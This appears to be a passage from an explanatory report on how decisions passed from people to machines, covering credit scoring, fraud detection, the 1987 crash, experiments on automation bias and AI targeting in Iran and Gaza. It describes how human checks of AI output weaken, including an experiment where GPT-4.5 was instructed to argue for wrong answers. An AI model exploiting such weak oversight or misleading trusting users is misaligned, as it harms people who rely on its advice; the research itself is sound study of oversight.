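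The experiments are compatible because adjusting a program's answer slightly differs from making the whole decision. The business lenders also dealt with customers they might know well, while a car buyer is usually a stranger. Although both experiments used programs much newer than the scorecards of the 1980s, they suggest that sending every difficult case to a person is a poor rule, and that a person is worth keeping where they have information the program lacks.

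As of 2026, American law allows lenders to approve or refuse consumer credit automatically, but they must not discriminate on prohibited grounds and must give refused applicants the specific reasons. In the European Union, people refused credit by a fully automated decision can generally demand a human review. Since a 2023 court ruling, this right can also cover the credit score if the lender relies heavily on it.

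### Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the mortgage underwriter

A mortgage is a far bigger risk than a department store account, and lenders automated mortgage decisions later. Two companies with government charters, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, bought a large share of American mortgages from the banks that made them. A bank could sell them a loan only if it followed their guidelines, so its underwriters spent days checking each application against the rules on income, debts and savings.

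In 1995 both companies introduced programs to do this, Desktop Underwriter at Fannie Mae and Loan Prospector at Freddie Mac. The lender entered the application, and the program fetched the credit reports and estimated the chance of default from the borrower's credit record, the size of the down payment and other facts. It sorted the applications into groups:

- An "accept" (or "approve") meant that the company would buy the loan without a full human review.
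- A "refer" sent the file to a human underwriter, who could look for reasons to approve it.
- A "caution" warned that the loan was unlikely to qualify as it stood.

Neither program formally refused anybody. The lender could still examine a referred loan by hand or keep it on its own books. The programs therefore had full authority to approve loans, while people made any refusals. This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from an institution that feared the programs' mistakes, but approvals made up most of the work, and a refusal was the decision most likely to end in court.

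Fair Isaac introduced its general-purpose credit score the same year. Marketplace says that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac decided to require one with every application, while the Federal Reserve says only that they recommended it. Either way, lenders who wanted to sell them loans had good reason to use the score.

Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn (2002), in *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending*, compared the program Loan Prospector with human underwriters. They used loans that Freddie Mac had bought in the early 1990s through a scheme for borrowers with modest incomes, because they already knew which borrowers had defaulted. Human underwriters who reviewed the files again would have accepted about 52% of the loans, and the 2000 version of Loan Prospector would have accepted about 87%. The loans that the underwriters accepted defaulted slightly more often than the group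 average, while those that the program accepted defaulted about 30% less often than average.

If those figures are right, the loans the underwriters would have turned down performed no worse than those they would have approved, and the 13% the program turned down must have defaulted at about three times the average rate. A bank has a strong reason to use a program that approves more people and still has fewer defaults.

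The comparison somewhat favours the program. The researchers worked for Freddie Mac, which had built it. All the loans had already been approved by one human underwriter, who had presumably rejected the obviously bad applicants, so the second group of people no longer had the easiest cases to catch. The program also used several years of data that nobody had when the loans were made. Even so, the gap is so large that these factors probably explain only part of it.

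Speed is less disputed. The programs answered within minutes, and a lender could promise a mortgage while the customer was still in the office.

Models for predicting loan defaults became less accurate over a decade as lenders changed how they chose borrowers. Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig (2015), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied subprime mortgages, which lenders make to riskier borrowers, from 1997 to 2006. Lenders were selling more and more of these loans to investors, who saw only a few recorded facts about each borrower, such as the credit score, so lenders stopped paying attention to anything else. A careful banker in 1997 might have turned away a man with a good score because his employer was about to close, but by 2006 lenders no longer asked about such things. A default model fitted to the earlier loans underestimated defaults on the later ones, especially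 among borrowers about whom a lender would have learned the most from a conversation.

Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's programs had not been built for most of these loans, and falling house prices caused much of the damage. But any scoring system can fail in the same way if its users know what it measures. After the crisis, lenders tightened their criteria and asked for more documents, but they did not return routine decisions to human underwriters. Underwriters would by then have been expensive to bring back, and no one had shown that they made better decisions.

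### Falcon and the stolen card

Thieves change their methods much faster than borrowers change their habits, so a fixed table of points would soon stop catching card fraud. HNC Software, a San Diego company, started selling a program called Falcon to card issuers in 1992. Falcon was a neural network, like the one that steered DARPA's van, and learned from past payments that banks had marked as legitimate or fraudulent.

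HNC applied for a patent the same year, *Fraud Detection Using Predictive Modeling*, which describes the method. For each payment the program worked roughly like this:

1. It received the details of the payment, such as the amount, the time and the type of shop.
2. It looked up a profile of how the cardholder usually spent money.
3. It calculated how unusual the payment was, for instance how many purchases there had been in the last few hours and how far the amount exceeded the normal one.
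4. The network combined these measures into a score. On Falcon's scale, which ran up to 999, a high score meant probable fraud.
5. The bank's system compared the score with a threshold that the bank had chosen.

Buying three televisions in an afternoon might be normal for a hotel owner but suspicious for a pensioner who usually buys groceries. A simple rule such as "query anything over $500" treats both customers alike. The patent also provides for giving reasons with a score, so that an analyst would know where to start.

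Falcon only produced a score, and each bank decided how to use it. Usually, a high score put the account in a queue for an analyst, who telephoned the cardholder. A bank could also set its authorisation system to decline payments above a certain score or to block the card until the customer called. In many early installations the score arrived after the bank had approved the payment, so it could only help to stop later fraud on the card. As computers became faster, more banks could act on the score while the customer was still at the till.

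A bank might, for example, send payments with fraud scores above 700 to an analyst and automatically decline any above 950. The same program would then keep a human in the loop for some payments and automate the decision for others. The choice of thresholds depended heavily on how many analysts the bank had. If a bank handles a million payments a day and its analysts can make 2,000 calls, a person or a program has to choose which payments they call about.

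The best published comparison with hand-written rules comes from a test of a rival product. Sushmito Ghosh and Douglas Reilly (1994), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection with a Neural-Network*, tested a system made by the company Nestor on two months of Mellon Bank payments that were not in its training data. It detected about ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the bank's rules did, with a twentieth of the false alarms. Reilly worked for Nestor, and the rules may have been poor. But the test used real accounts and real frauds, and most claims for expert systems lacked such evidence.

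This is some of the better evidence that greater machine intelligence makes delegation more likely. Blocking cards automatically does harm mainly by embarrassing honest customers, so a bank can let a program block cards if it raises a twentieth as many false alarms as an older program that could not be given that power. The evidence does not include a record of how often banks actually let programs block cards as the programs improved.

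Learning also eased the maintenance problem that had ended many expert systems. When thieves found a new trick, HNC could retrain the network on recent frauds. The patent describes a system that monitors its own performance and triggers the development of a new model when results get worse. Like XCON, Falcon still needed people to maintain it. They had to label the frauds and check the new model, but they no longer had to describe each new trick. HNC merged with Fair Isaac in 2002, so one company then owned both the best-known credit score and the best-known fraud score.

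### Why advice sold badly and decisions sold well

Thomas Davenport and Jeanne Harris thought they saw a general pattern in these industries. In their 2005 MIT Sloan Management Review article, *Automated Decision Making Comes of Age*, they asked why companies were buying programs that made decisions after showing little enthusiasm for programs that helped managers make them.

They argued that decision-support systems had usually needed skilled users and had been separate from the software that ran the business. A manager studied the figures in one program, made a decision, and carried it out in another. The newer systems were part of the workflow. When an application arrived over the network, the program applied its rules and statistics and sent out the offer. Companies got consistent decisions, lower labour costs and more use from scarce experts. Andrews (2005), in a sceptical blog post,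 *"no touch" service*, highlighted the ambition to process cases without human intervention, leaving people to handle only the exceptions.

In *Decision Evolution*, a CIO column from the year before, Davenport named financial services as the heaviest user of the new systems. They combined the rules of expert systems with the statistics of decision support, two earlier technologies he considered disappointing. They suited decisions that came up often, had to be made quickly and depended on well-understood factors. He also expected them to eliminate many entry-level jobs.

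The computing scholar Daniel Power (2005), in *Is decision automation a hot topic?*, disputed this account of how decision automation developed. He denied that decision support had failed or that it required statistical training. He argued that decision support and automation did different jobs and that companies needed both. Decision support was for questions that still needed some human judgement, as when a manager wants to see how a forecast changes if sales fall. Power agreed with Davenport that automation was spreading.

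Power is probably right that Davenport dismissed decision support too quickly. The success of spreadsheets alone would make that dismissal hard to defend. Davenport also had ties to Accenture, a consulting firm with an interest in selling projects that automated decisions. But Davenport's explanation fits lending well. Advice improves a decision, but the lender still has to pay the person who makes it, and in consumer credit lenders mainly wanted to save that salary.

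### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

Share traders had a different problem. They made fewer decisions than a card issuer, but a price could change while they were making one.

Portfolio insurance was a way for a pension fund to limit its losses. Its inventors, the finance professors Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, sold it from the early 1980s with their partner John O'Brien. The fund followed a formula, holding fewer shares as prices fell and more as they rose. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a fund worth $100 million must not fall below $90 million, and it keeps five times the difference, $50 million, in shares. If the market drops by 10%, the shares are worth $45 million and the fund $95 million. The difference is now $5 million, so the fund has to cut its shareholding to $25 million by selling $20 million of shares.

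Selling by formula when the price falls works well for one fund. If many funds do it at once, their selling pushes the price down further, and the formula then requires all of them to sell again.

Most insurers sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows the whole market, because these were cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares. Index arbitrage spread the selling to the shares themselves. When futures became cheaper than the shares they represented, arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold the shares, using a computer link that sent orders for a whole basket of shares to the New York Stock Exchange at once. People called this program trading, but the term covered any large basket of shares sent in together, and a person had often decided to send it.

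On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. A commission appointed by President Reagan and led by the banker Nicholas Brady reported in January 1988 that bad news about trade and taxes had started the decline the week before. By the end of that week, the insurers had sold less than $4 billion of the $12 billion or more that their formulas required, so everybody in the market could guess that more selling was coming.

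On the Monday, portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, more than 40% of the day's futures volume excluding trades by the exchange's own floor dealers. Three of them also sold just under $2 billion of shares in New York, where total trading was about $21 billion. One insurer sold thirteen blocks of nearly $100 million each, one after another. The commission blamed "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by insurers and a few mutual funds, as well as traders who sold because they expected the insurers to sell more.

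The traders in that last group were people using their own judgement, and they correctly expected that a program would soon be selling at any price. Because the program was predictable, they had a reason to act faster than it did.

The economist Richard Roll thought the commission had focused on the wrong thing. In *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988), he compared 23 stock markets. All of them fell that month, 19 by more than 20%, and the American fall was among the smallest in local currency. Most of these countries had little or no portfolio insurance. The Dow had also fallen by about 13% in one day in October 1929, before computers existed.

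Roll's comparison makes it unlikely that portfolio insurance was the underlying cause of a worldwide fall, but it is weaker evidence about why so much of the American decline took place within a few hours. The commission's records of who sold what and when show very heavy selling by a few institutions following similar formulas. It is reasonable to think that prices would have fallen without the formulas, but less steeply.

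Whichever side is right, the machines were not very intelligent, since the formula fits on a page. The funds' managers had decided in advance when to sell, as armies do when they make hard choices before a battle, and had not considered what would happen if everybody else had made the same choice. The computers did not act entirely alone either, because staff at the insurers still placed many of the orders. The missing $8 billion of sales shows that the formula's instructions were not carried out automatically.

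### Stopping the market to think

The Brady Commission recommended "circuit breakers", and the exchanges adopted them in October 1988. If the Dow fell by 250 points in a day, trading stopped for an hour, and if it fell by 400, trading stopped for two hours. The pauses were meant to give people time to find out what was happening, raise money and decide whether they really wanted to sell.

The exchanges first had to use the trading halts on 27 October 1997, by which time the limits were 350 and 550 points. Trading stopped for half an hour at about 2:35 pm. After it resumed, prices fell so fast that they reached the second limit within 25 minutes, which closed the market for the day. Some traders had apparently hurried to sell before the next halt. A pause can therefore add to panic as well as give people time to think. The fall was only about 7%, far too small to justify closing the market,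 and the exchanges soon replaced the point limits with percentages.

Under rules in force since 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, a broader index, falls 7%, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The market reached the first limit on four days in March 2020. It never reached the second, although nobody can say how far prices would have fallen without the pauses.

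Computers meanwhile took over more of the trading itself. By 2005 a fund manager who wanted to buy a million shares could give the order to a program that split it into thousands of small purchases, timed to avoid pushing up the price. On Nasdaq, computers matched most buyers with sellers. The New York Stock Exchange let computers execute small orders, but human specialists on its floor still handled most of its trading. The exchange automated much of that work over the next two years. Terrence Hendershott and Pamela Moulton (2011) found in *Automation, Speed, and Stock Market Quality* that the change cut the time to execute a typical order from ten seconds to less than one.

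At most firms a person still decided what to own. A few hedge funds had already given that decision to their models as well.

### What pushed each decision

Like the bank in the delegation model, lenders would probably have accepted a slightly worse program for small loans to save wages. But the programs were often better, so after about 1990 it is hard to separate the effect of saving wages from the effect of better decisions. The causes are easier to separate in fraud detection. The number of payments made a machine necessary, but hand-written rules worked poorly, and automatic blocking was a nuisance until a learning system made it acceptable.

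Rivalry played some part in lending too. A bank that took a week to answer lost customers to one that took five minutes. But it could keep the patient ones or offer a lower rate, and losing the others did not make its remaining loans any worse. In trading, a rival's speed does direct harm, because anyone who needs ten seconds to react to bad news will be buying from people who have already reacted to it. Traders therefore have a reason to automate even with very crude programs, such as the formulas used in 1987.

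It also explains why the exchanges had to impose the halts on everybody. A trader who alone stopped to think for an hour would have lost out to the others, just as either navy in the delegation model would lose out if it alone went back to relying on its officers. A common rule removed the penalty for being slow. Exchanges have kept such rules for almost four decades, even as trading programs became much better, and no competitor has forced them to give up the pauses. When a halt ends, though, the programs start trading at full speed again.

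## Experiments on people who approve a machine's advice

Loan officers, card authorizers and Patriot crews had some right to reject what a computer recommended, but the records rarely show how often the computer was wrong and nobody noticed. Experiments can measure this, because the researcher decides in advance when the machine will give bad advice and then counts how many people follow it.

### A flight simulator with an unreliable aid

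*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that prompted them. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students had to use a joystick to stay on a moving target and press a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. For half of them, a computer announced these events and displayed which button to press. The researchers told these students that the computer could make mistakes, but that the gauges and the map were always right. There were 100 events over eight sessions of about eight minutes each. The computer failed to announce six of them and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions.

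| Average per student | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the computer got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among the 6 events it failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions obeyed, out of 6 | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses overall, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

An error of omission is missing an event because the machine gave no warning, and an error of commission is obeying a wrong instruction. Of the students who used the computer, only one made no errors of commission, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

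According to the abstract of the published article, people without the computer did better. In the NASA figures, this is true only of the 12 events on which the computer failed. Students who used the computer gave about six fewer correct responses on those events, but about 11 more on the other 88. The computer therefore helped overall if all mistakes were equally serious, but the students would have been better off without it if a mistake on one of the 12 did twice as much harm as a mistake on one of the 88.

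On average, the students underrated the computer, guessing that it was right a little over 80% of the time when the true figure was 94%. This suggests that many had simply stopped comparing its instructions with the gauges. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then tested remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error, though that person also had multiplication problems to solve. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction did not help, and neither did telling students that they *must* verify. Students whose training explained the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Requiring one or two people to check the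 machine may therefore add much less control than it seems to.

### Giving up on a machine after it errs

Other experiments have found the opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, for example of how well business students would do. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster.

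In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly people react to errors by generative AI, a newer kind of tool. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

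The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. Participants who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen should have bid up to $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25. A twenty-cent increase in the tool's apparent value therefore raised bids by only six cents, and people undervalued the best version most. Part of the gap may be reasonable, because participants had to write the descriptions themselves and may have doubted they could do it well.

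Differences in whether people noticed the machine's errors may help reconcile the two tendencies. Dietvorst's participants saw the model's mistakes before deciding whether to use it at all, whereas Skitka's students had to find the mistakes themselves while busy with a joystick. People can turn against a machine only for errors they notice, and they notice fewer when they are busy or have no other source of information. Self-confidence also matters, because people who expect to do well alone have less reason to accept help.

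### Friendly or enemy aircraft?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, relied on advice in a military task. After five practice rounds, participants had to decide whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

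People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners distrust AI, that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in it, and that people who know more rely on it about as much as they should.

The switching rates alone do not establish this, because people should change their answers when the advice is right. The most knowledgeable people also switched less often than the beginners whom Horowitz and Kahn call averse. The accuracy figures provide some better evidence. Among people who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. But few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000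 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. They analyzed the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

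Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the rounds where it gave any, and the public did so in 9.0%. But the AI's advice was wrong in only about half of the rounds where it gave any. When Kahn and colleagues counted only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Military training may explain the difference, since cadets take courses on technology and decision-making. But West Point also selects its students, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the public had answered three years earlier, when AI was less familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference, but the study cannot separate the effects of training and selection.

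The cadets paid more attention than the public to whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when it was described as still undergoing tests. For the public, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. This supports the "more likely" version of the claim for people who know what testing means, though the participants only read a description of the adviser and did not see its record.

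Kahn and colleagues found no difference in algorithm aversion between cadets (44.4%) and the public (45.1%). However, the totals suggest that they counted everyone who received correct advice and kept their answer, including people who were already right. Somebody who says "enemy" and keeps that answer when the AI agrees has not rejected its advice. The figures therefore do not show whether military training changes algorithm aversion.

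### Advisers with good and bad records

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) let people discover for themselves how good an AI adviser was. University students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model that is no longer available. The researchers controlled the model's accuracy by telling it which answer to argue for.

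In the third experiment, some of the 420 students got only a one-line hint, while the others had conversations with the model. The model argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some students and in none with the rest. The fifth conversation was about a question the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of students in the conversation groups who gave up their correct answer.

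| | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Student learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Student got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

When students got feedback, those whose model had a good record were more than three times as likely to accept its error. Without feedback, the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, about 90% of students accepted the model's answer to questions they were unsure about, whatever its record. The students mostly trusted the model from the beginning and stopped only when they found out that it had been wrong.

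These experiments are among the most direct tests of whether people defer more to a machine as it improves. People did defer more, but only when they could tell that the machine was better. Many real decisions give no quick feedback on whether the machine was right. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn whether a loan was bad.

The 67% who accepted the error were not necessarily careless. The model had already corrected them on two questions they had answered wrongly with great confidence, so it was reasonable to think it might be right again. A good adviser that is occasionally wrong will mislead people who trust it for good reasons, as well as people who have stopped thinking.

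### How much checking is enough?

Jones and colleagues measured whether people accepted the model's answers, not how carefully they checked them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes the checking mathematically. A simple version of this account shows why a sensible person may check less as a machine improves.

Suppose a piece of the machine's work contains an error with probability *q*. After *t* minutes of checking, the chance that the worker has still not found the error is exp(−*kt*), where *k* measures how easy errors are to find. A missed error costs *L*, and each minute of checking costs *c*. The worker's expected cost is

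*qL* exp(−*kt*) + *ct*.

The worker should stop when another minute would cost more than it saves. The share of finished work that still contains an error is then

*q* exp(−*kt*) = *c*/(*kL*).

The right-hand side does not include *q*. As long as some checking is worthwhile, a better machine saves time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through.

For example, suppose checking costs $1 a minute, a missed error costs $100, and *k* is 0.5. If the machine errs 20% of the time, the worker should check for 4.6 minutes and will let through errors in 2% of cases. If a better machine errs 4% of the time, the worker should check for only 1.4 minutes, and the final error rate is still 2%. Once the machine's own error rate falls to 2%, the worker should stop checking. The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model makes the same choice, investigating less when the subordinate knows more.

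Suppose a worker mistakes the first machine for the second and also checks for 1.4 minutes. Errors then get through in 10% of cases. Timing the two workers would not show which one is relying on the machine sensibly and which one is failing to catch its errors.

*Counting the Bandages* tested some of its predictions on AI reviewers, so it is not evidence that people behave this way, but there are some signs that they do. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who use AI agents said that repeated success made further checking seem less worthwhile. Some had deliberately checked less to save time. One realised how little they were checking only after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less when answering medical questions, and did worse. That study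 compared people with and without AI, but did not compare good AI with bad.

People also check less when checking is hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people given explanations by a language model accepted more of its answers when these were lists or summaries, possibly to avoid the work of verifying them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people reviewing an AI agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

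Greater machine intelligence can therefore shift decisions to machines in a second way. A more capable machine can take on longer and more complicated work, which is harder to check, so people may accept more of what it produces even if it is no more accurate than before.

### Higher stakes and professional users

Students in an experiment have little to lose by being wrong, and in most of these studies they could not have caused any harm. Rewards for accuracy change behaviour somewhat. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. People with access to it almost stopped admitting that they did not know the answer. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants consulted the AI less often and got more answers right, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people who had no AI.

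Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots in simulated flights with modern cockpit displays. Pilots who felt personally accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers' own attempts to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect. Careful pilots may both feel responsible and check their instruments, in which case threatening careless pilots with blame would not make them careful.

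The sessions were also short. Skitka's students flew for just over an hour, and the cadets' survey took about 12 minutes. An underwriter may use the same program for years, which could teach her when it fails but could also make her complacent, as happened with Patriot crews. If the program almost never makes an error, she also gets little practice at finding one. A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

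### Advice without a verdict

How much people rely on a machine also depends on how it presents its advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes ten experiments in which people judged whether sentences written by AI were true. They relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed its own verdict and confidence, but not when it showed only search results and relevant evidence. In terms of Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages of work, people kept more of the decision when the machine gathered information and left the choice to them.

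This matters most in cases that are difficult for the machine. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped people on the questions it got right but did not meaningfully help them on the others. When the model was wrong, people who saw its output adopted its answer more than half the time. If a bank sends doubtful applications to a loan officer who can already see the computer's recommendation, the officer may often repeat it.

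## Target selection and attack drones, 2023 to 2026

The volunteers in those experiments judged ten aircraft or discussed a few exam questions. Since 2023, officers in several armed forces have had to judge hundreds or thousands of possible targets that a program helped to find. Some attack drones have also begun to steer themselves to the target after their pilots lose contact. The evidence for the common claim that a machine made the decision in a particular attack is usually thin, because armies keep the relevant records secret.

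### From sensor to strike

Armed forces that use software to find targets differ in the details, but the work generally goes like this:

1. Drones, satellites, radars and listening posts collect pictures and signals.
2. An image-recognition program marks objects that look like, say, missile launchers.
3. Software compares each object with other information, such as radio messages from the same place, and puts it on a map.
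4. An analyst accepts or rejects the find. If he accepts it, it becomes a proposed target.
5. Staff officers check the target against a list of protected places, estimate how many civilians could die and ask for legal advice.
6. Software suggests which aircraft, gun or missile could hit the target in time, and a commander approves or refuses the strike.
7. A crew attacks, and analysts look at new pictures to see what they hit.

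The analyst decides what the object is, and the commander decides whether to attack it. The commander rarely looks at the original pictures, so his approval is a weak safeguard if the analyst accepted the program's label without checking it.

### What Maven does

The US armed forces do much of this work on the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video for objects. Maven now puts information from many sensors on one map, marks possible targets and suggests weapons. Officers also use it to pass a target from one desk to the next, so everyone can see which checks remain.

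The best-known figures on how much labour Maven saves come from *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University. It reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the work of a targeting staff of about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

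The comparison is rough because the corps tested its methods in exercises, while the staff of 2003 were running a real war. Some of the saving must also come from faster networks and better screens. A proper test would give both staffs the same targets and count their mistakes as well as their decisions.

Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that one targeting officer could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The article also said that soldiers in the corps recognised a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow.

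The program recognised tanks less well than the Army's soldiers did, but the Army used it because it could search far more pictures. Soldiers still checked what it found and could reject its false detections, but they might never see a tank it had missed. The program had therefore taken over some decisions about where people should look.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Maven in early 2024 to help find targets for strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria. The command also tried a program that recommended weapons and plans of attack. Schuyler Moore, the command's technology officer, told Bloomberg that this program often did worse than people.

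### The campaign against Iran

The same command seems to have given software a larger role two years later. American forces began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Central Command claimed they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Post reported, citing unnamed people, that Maven had used Anthropic's language model Claude to help suggest hundreds of targets and rank them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his staff used AI to sort through data but people always made the final decision to shoot.

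If the Post's account is right, this is some of the better evidence that greater machine intelligence makes delegation more likely. The command had been disappointed by a weak program and then gave similar work to a much more capable one. But the need had also changed, since a staff that can rank 85 targets by hand may not be able to rank 1,000.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but officers may have had longer for each, because many people can check targets at the same time and planners can examine an airfield or a naval base months before a war. The opinion article *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, in Homeland Security Newswire, credits AI-assisted systems with helping to achieve the pace. That is plausible, but Central Command has not published how many targets a program found first or how many of its suggestions officers rejected.

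One strike hit an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. The Pentagon opened an investigation. In March the New York Times reported that a preliminary inquiry blamed the US military, whose officers had relied on old data from when the school building was part of the base.

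Public evidence has not established that AI had any part in choosing the school. Officers with paper maps could have made the same mistake from the same data. Software may still have contributed if the pace it allowed left people less time to notice an outdated entry. Several targeting experts, however, told Bloomberg that more automation could help. For example, a program could compare each target with public maps and flag any that appeared to be a school for a person to check again. This would require fairly little machine intelligence, and people would still make the decision.

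In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough for people to keep control of targeting decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments on automation bias support their warning, but they can't show how carefully Central Command's officers worked.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed account of people approving targets suggested by a program comes from Gaza. In two articles for +972 Magazine, published in November 2023 and April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described two systems used by the Israeli military. The Gospel suggested buildings to attack, and Lavender suggested people.

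According to six Israeli intelligence officers whom Abraham interviewed, the Lavender program learned the characteristics of known militants and then gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they matched. Officers chose the cut-off score. At one point the program marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

The officers said the military checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. After that, the officers could treat its list almost as an order. They spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm the target was a man.

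If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it had only a loose link to a militant group or none. Checking that they were men would have caught very few of these errors, because a man the program had marked by mistake would pass. At 20 seconds each, one person could have checked the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

The Israeli military denied this account. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence from different sources, and said it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. Under its rules, analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

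Outsiders can verify some of this. In November 2023, the military's website described the Gospel as a way to produce targets quickly. Earlier that year, an officer from its signals intelligence unit explained in a public lecture how a machine-learning system ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. The officer said the unit had used the system in fighting in 2021. That makes the broadest version of the denial hard to accept. But the officer also said that people made the decisions, and the lecture does not show how staff used the system two years after that fighting.

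The 20-second checks, the 37,000 names and the 10% error rate all depend on the anonymous officers' accounts. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 supported their separate claim that the military had let officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in a single strike. No public record links a particular death to a Lavender score. The Cipher Brief states as an observed fact that people rubber-stamped AI recommendations in Gaza, which goes somewhat further than the evidence.

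If Abraham's sources are right, choosing the individual had largely passed to the program, and the officer's approval was a formality. Senior officers still chose the cut-off and the number of civilians they were willing to kill. They had also decided to attack junior militants at home, which the military had previously done only with important commanders. That decision created far more cases than analysts could investigate in the old way. The military seems to have extended Lavender's authority after testing its accuracy on a sample. But it knew that about one name in ten was wrong, so the demand for targets probably explains the change better than the program's quality does.

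### When jamming cuts the link

In Ukraine the machine usually enters at the other end of the process, during the last seconds of an attack. A pilot flies a small explosive drone by watching live video from its camera. The radio link often fails near the target, because the drone has dropped behind trees or buildings or because an enemy transmitter is drowning out the signal. Onboard guidance deals with this in four steps:

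1. The pilot finds a target, such as a truck, and marks it on the screen.
2. A small computer on the drone stores the pattern of pixels inside the mark.
3. It looks for the same pattern in each new picture and steers to keep it in the centre.
4. If the link fails, the drone keeps flying towards the pattern until it hits or loses sight of it.

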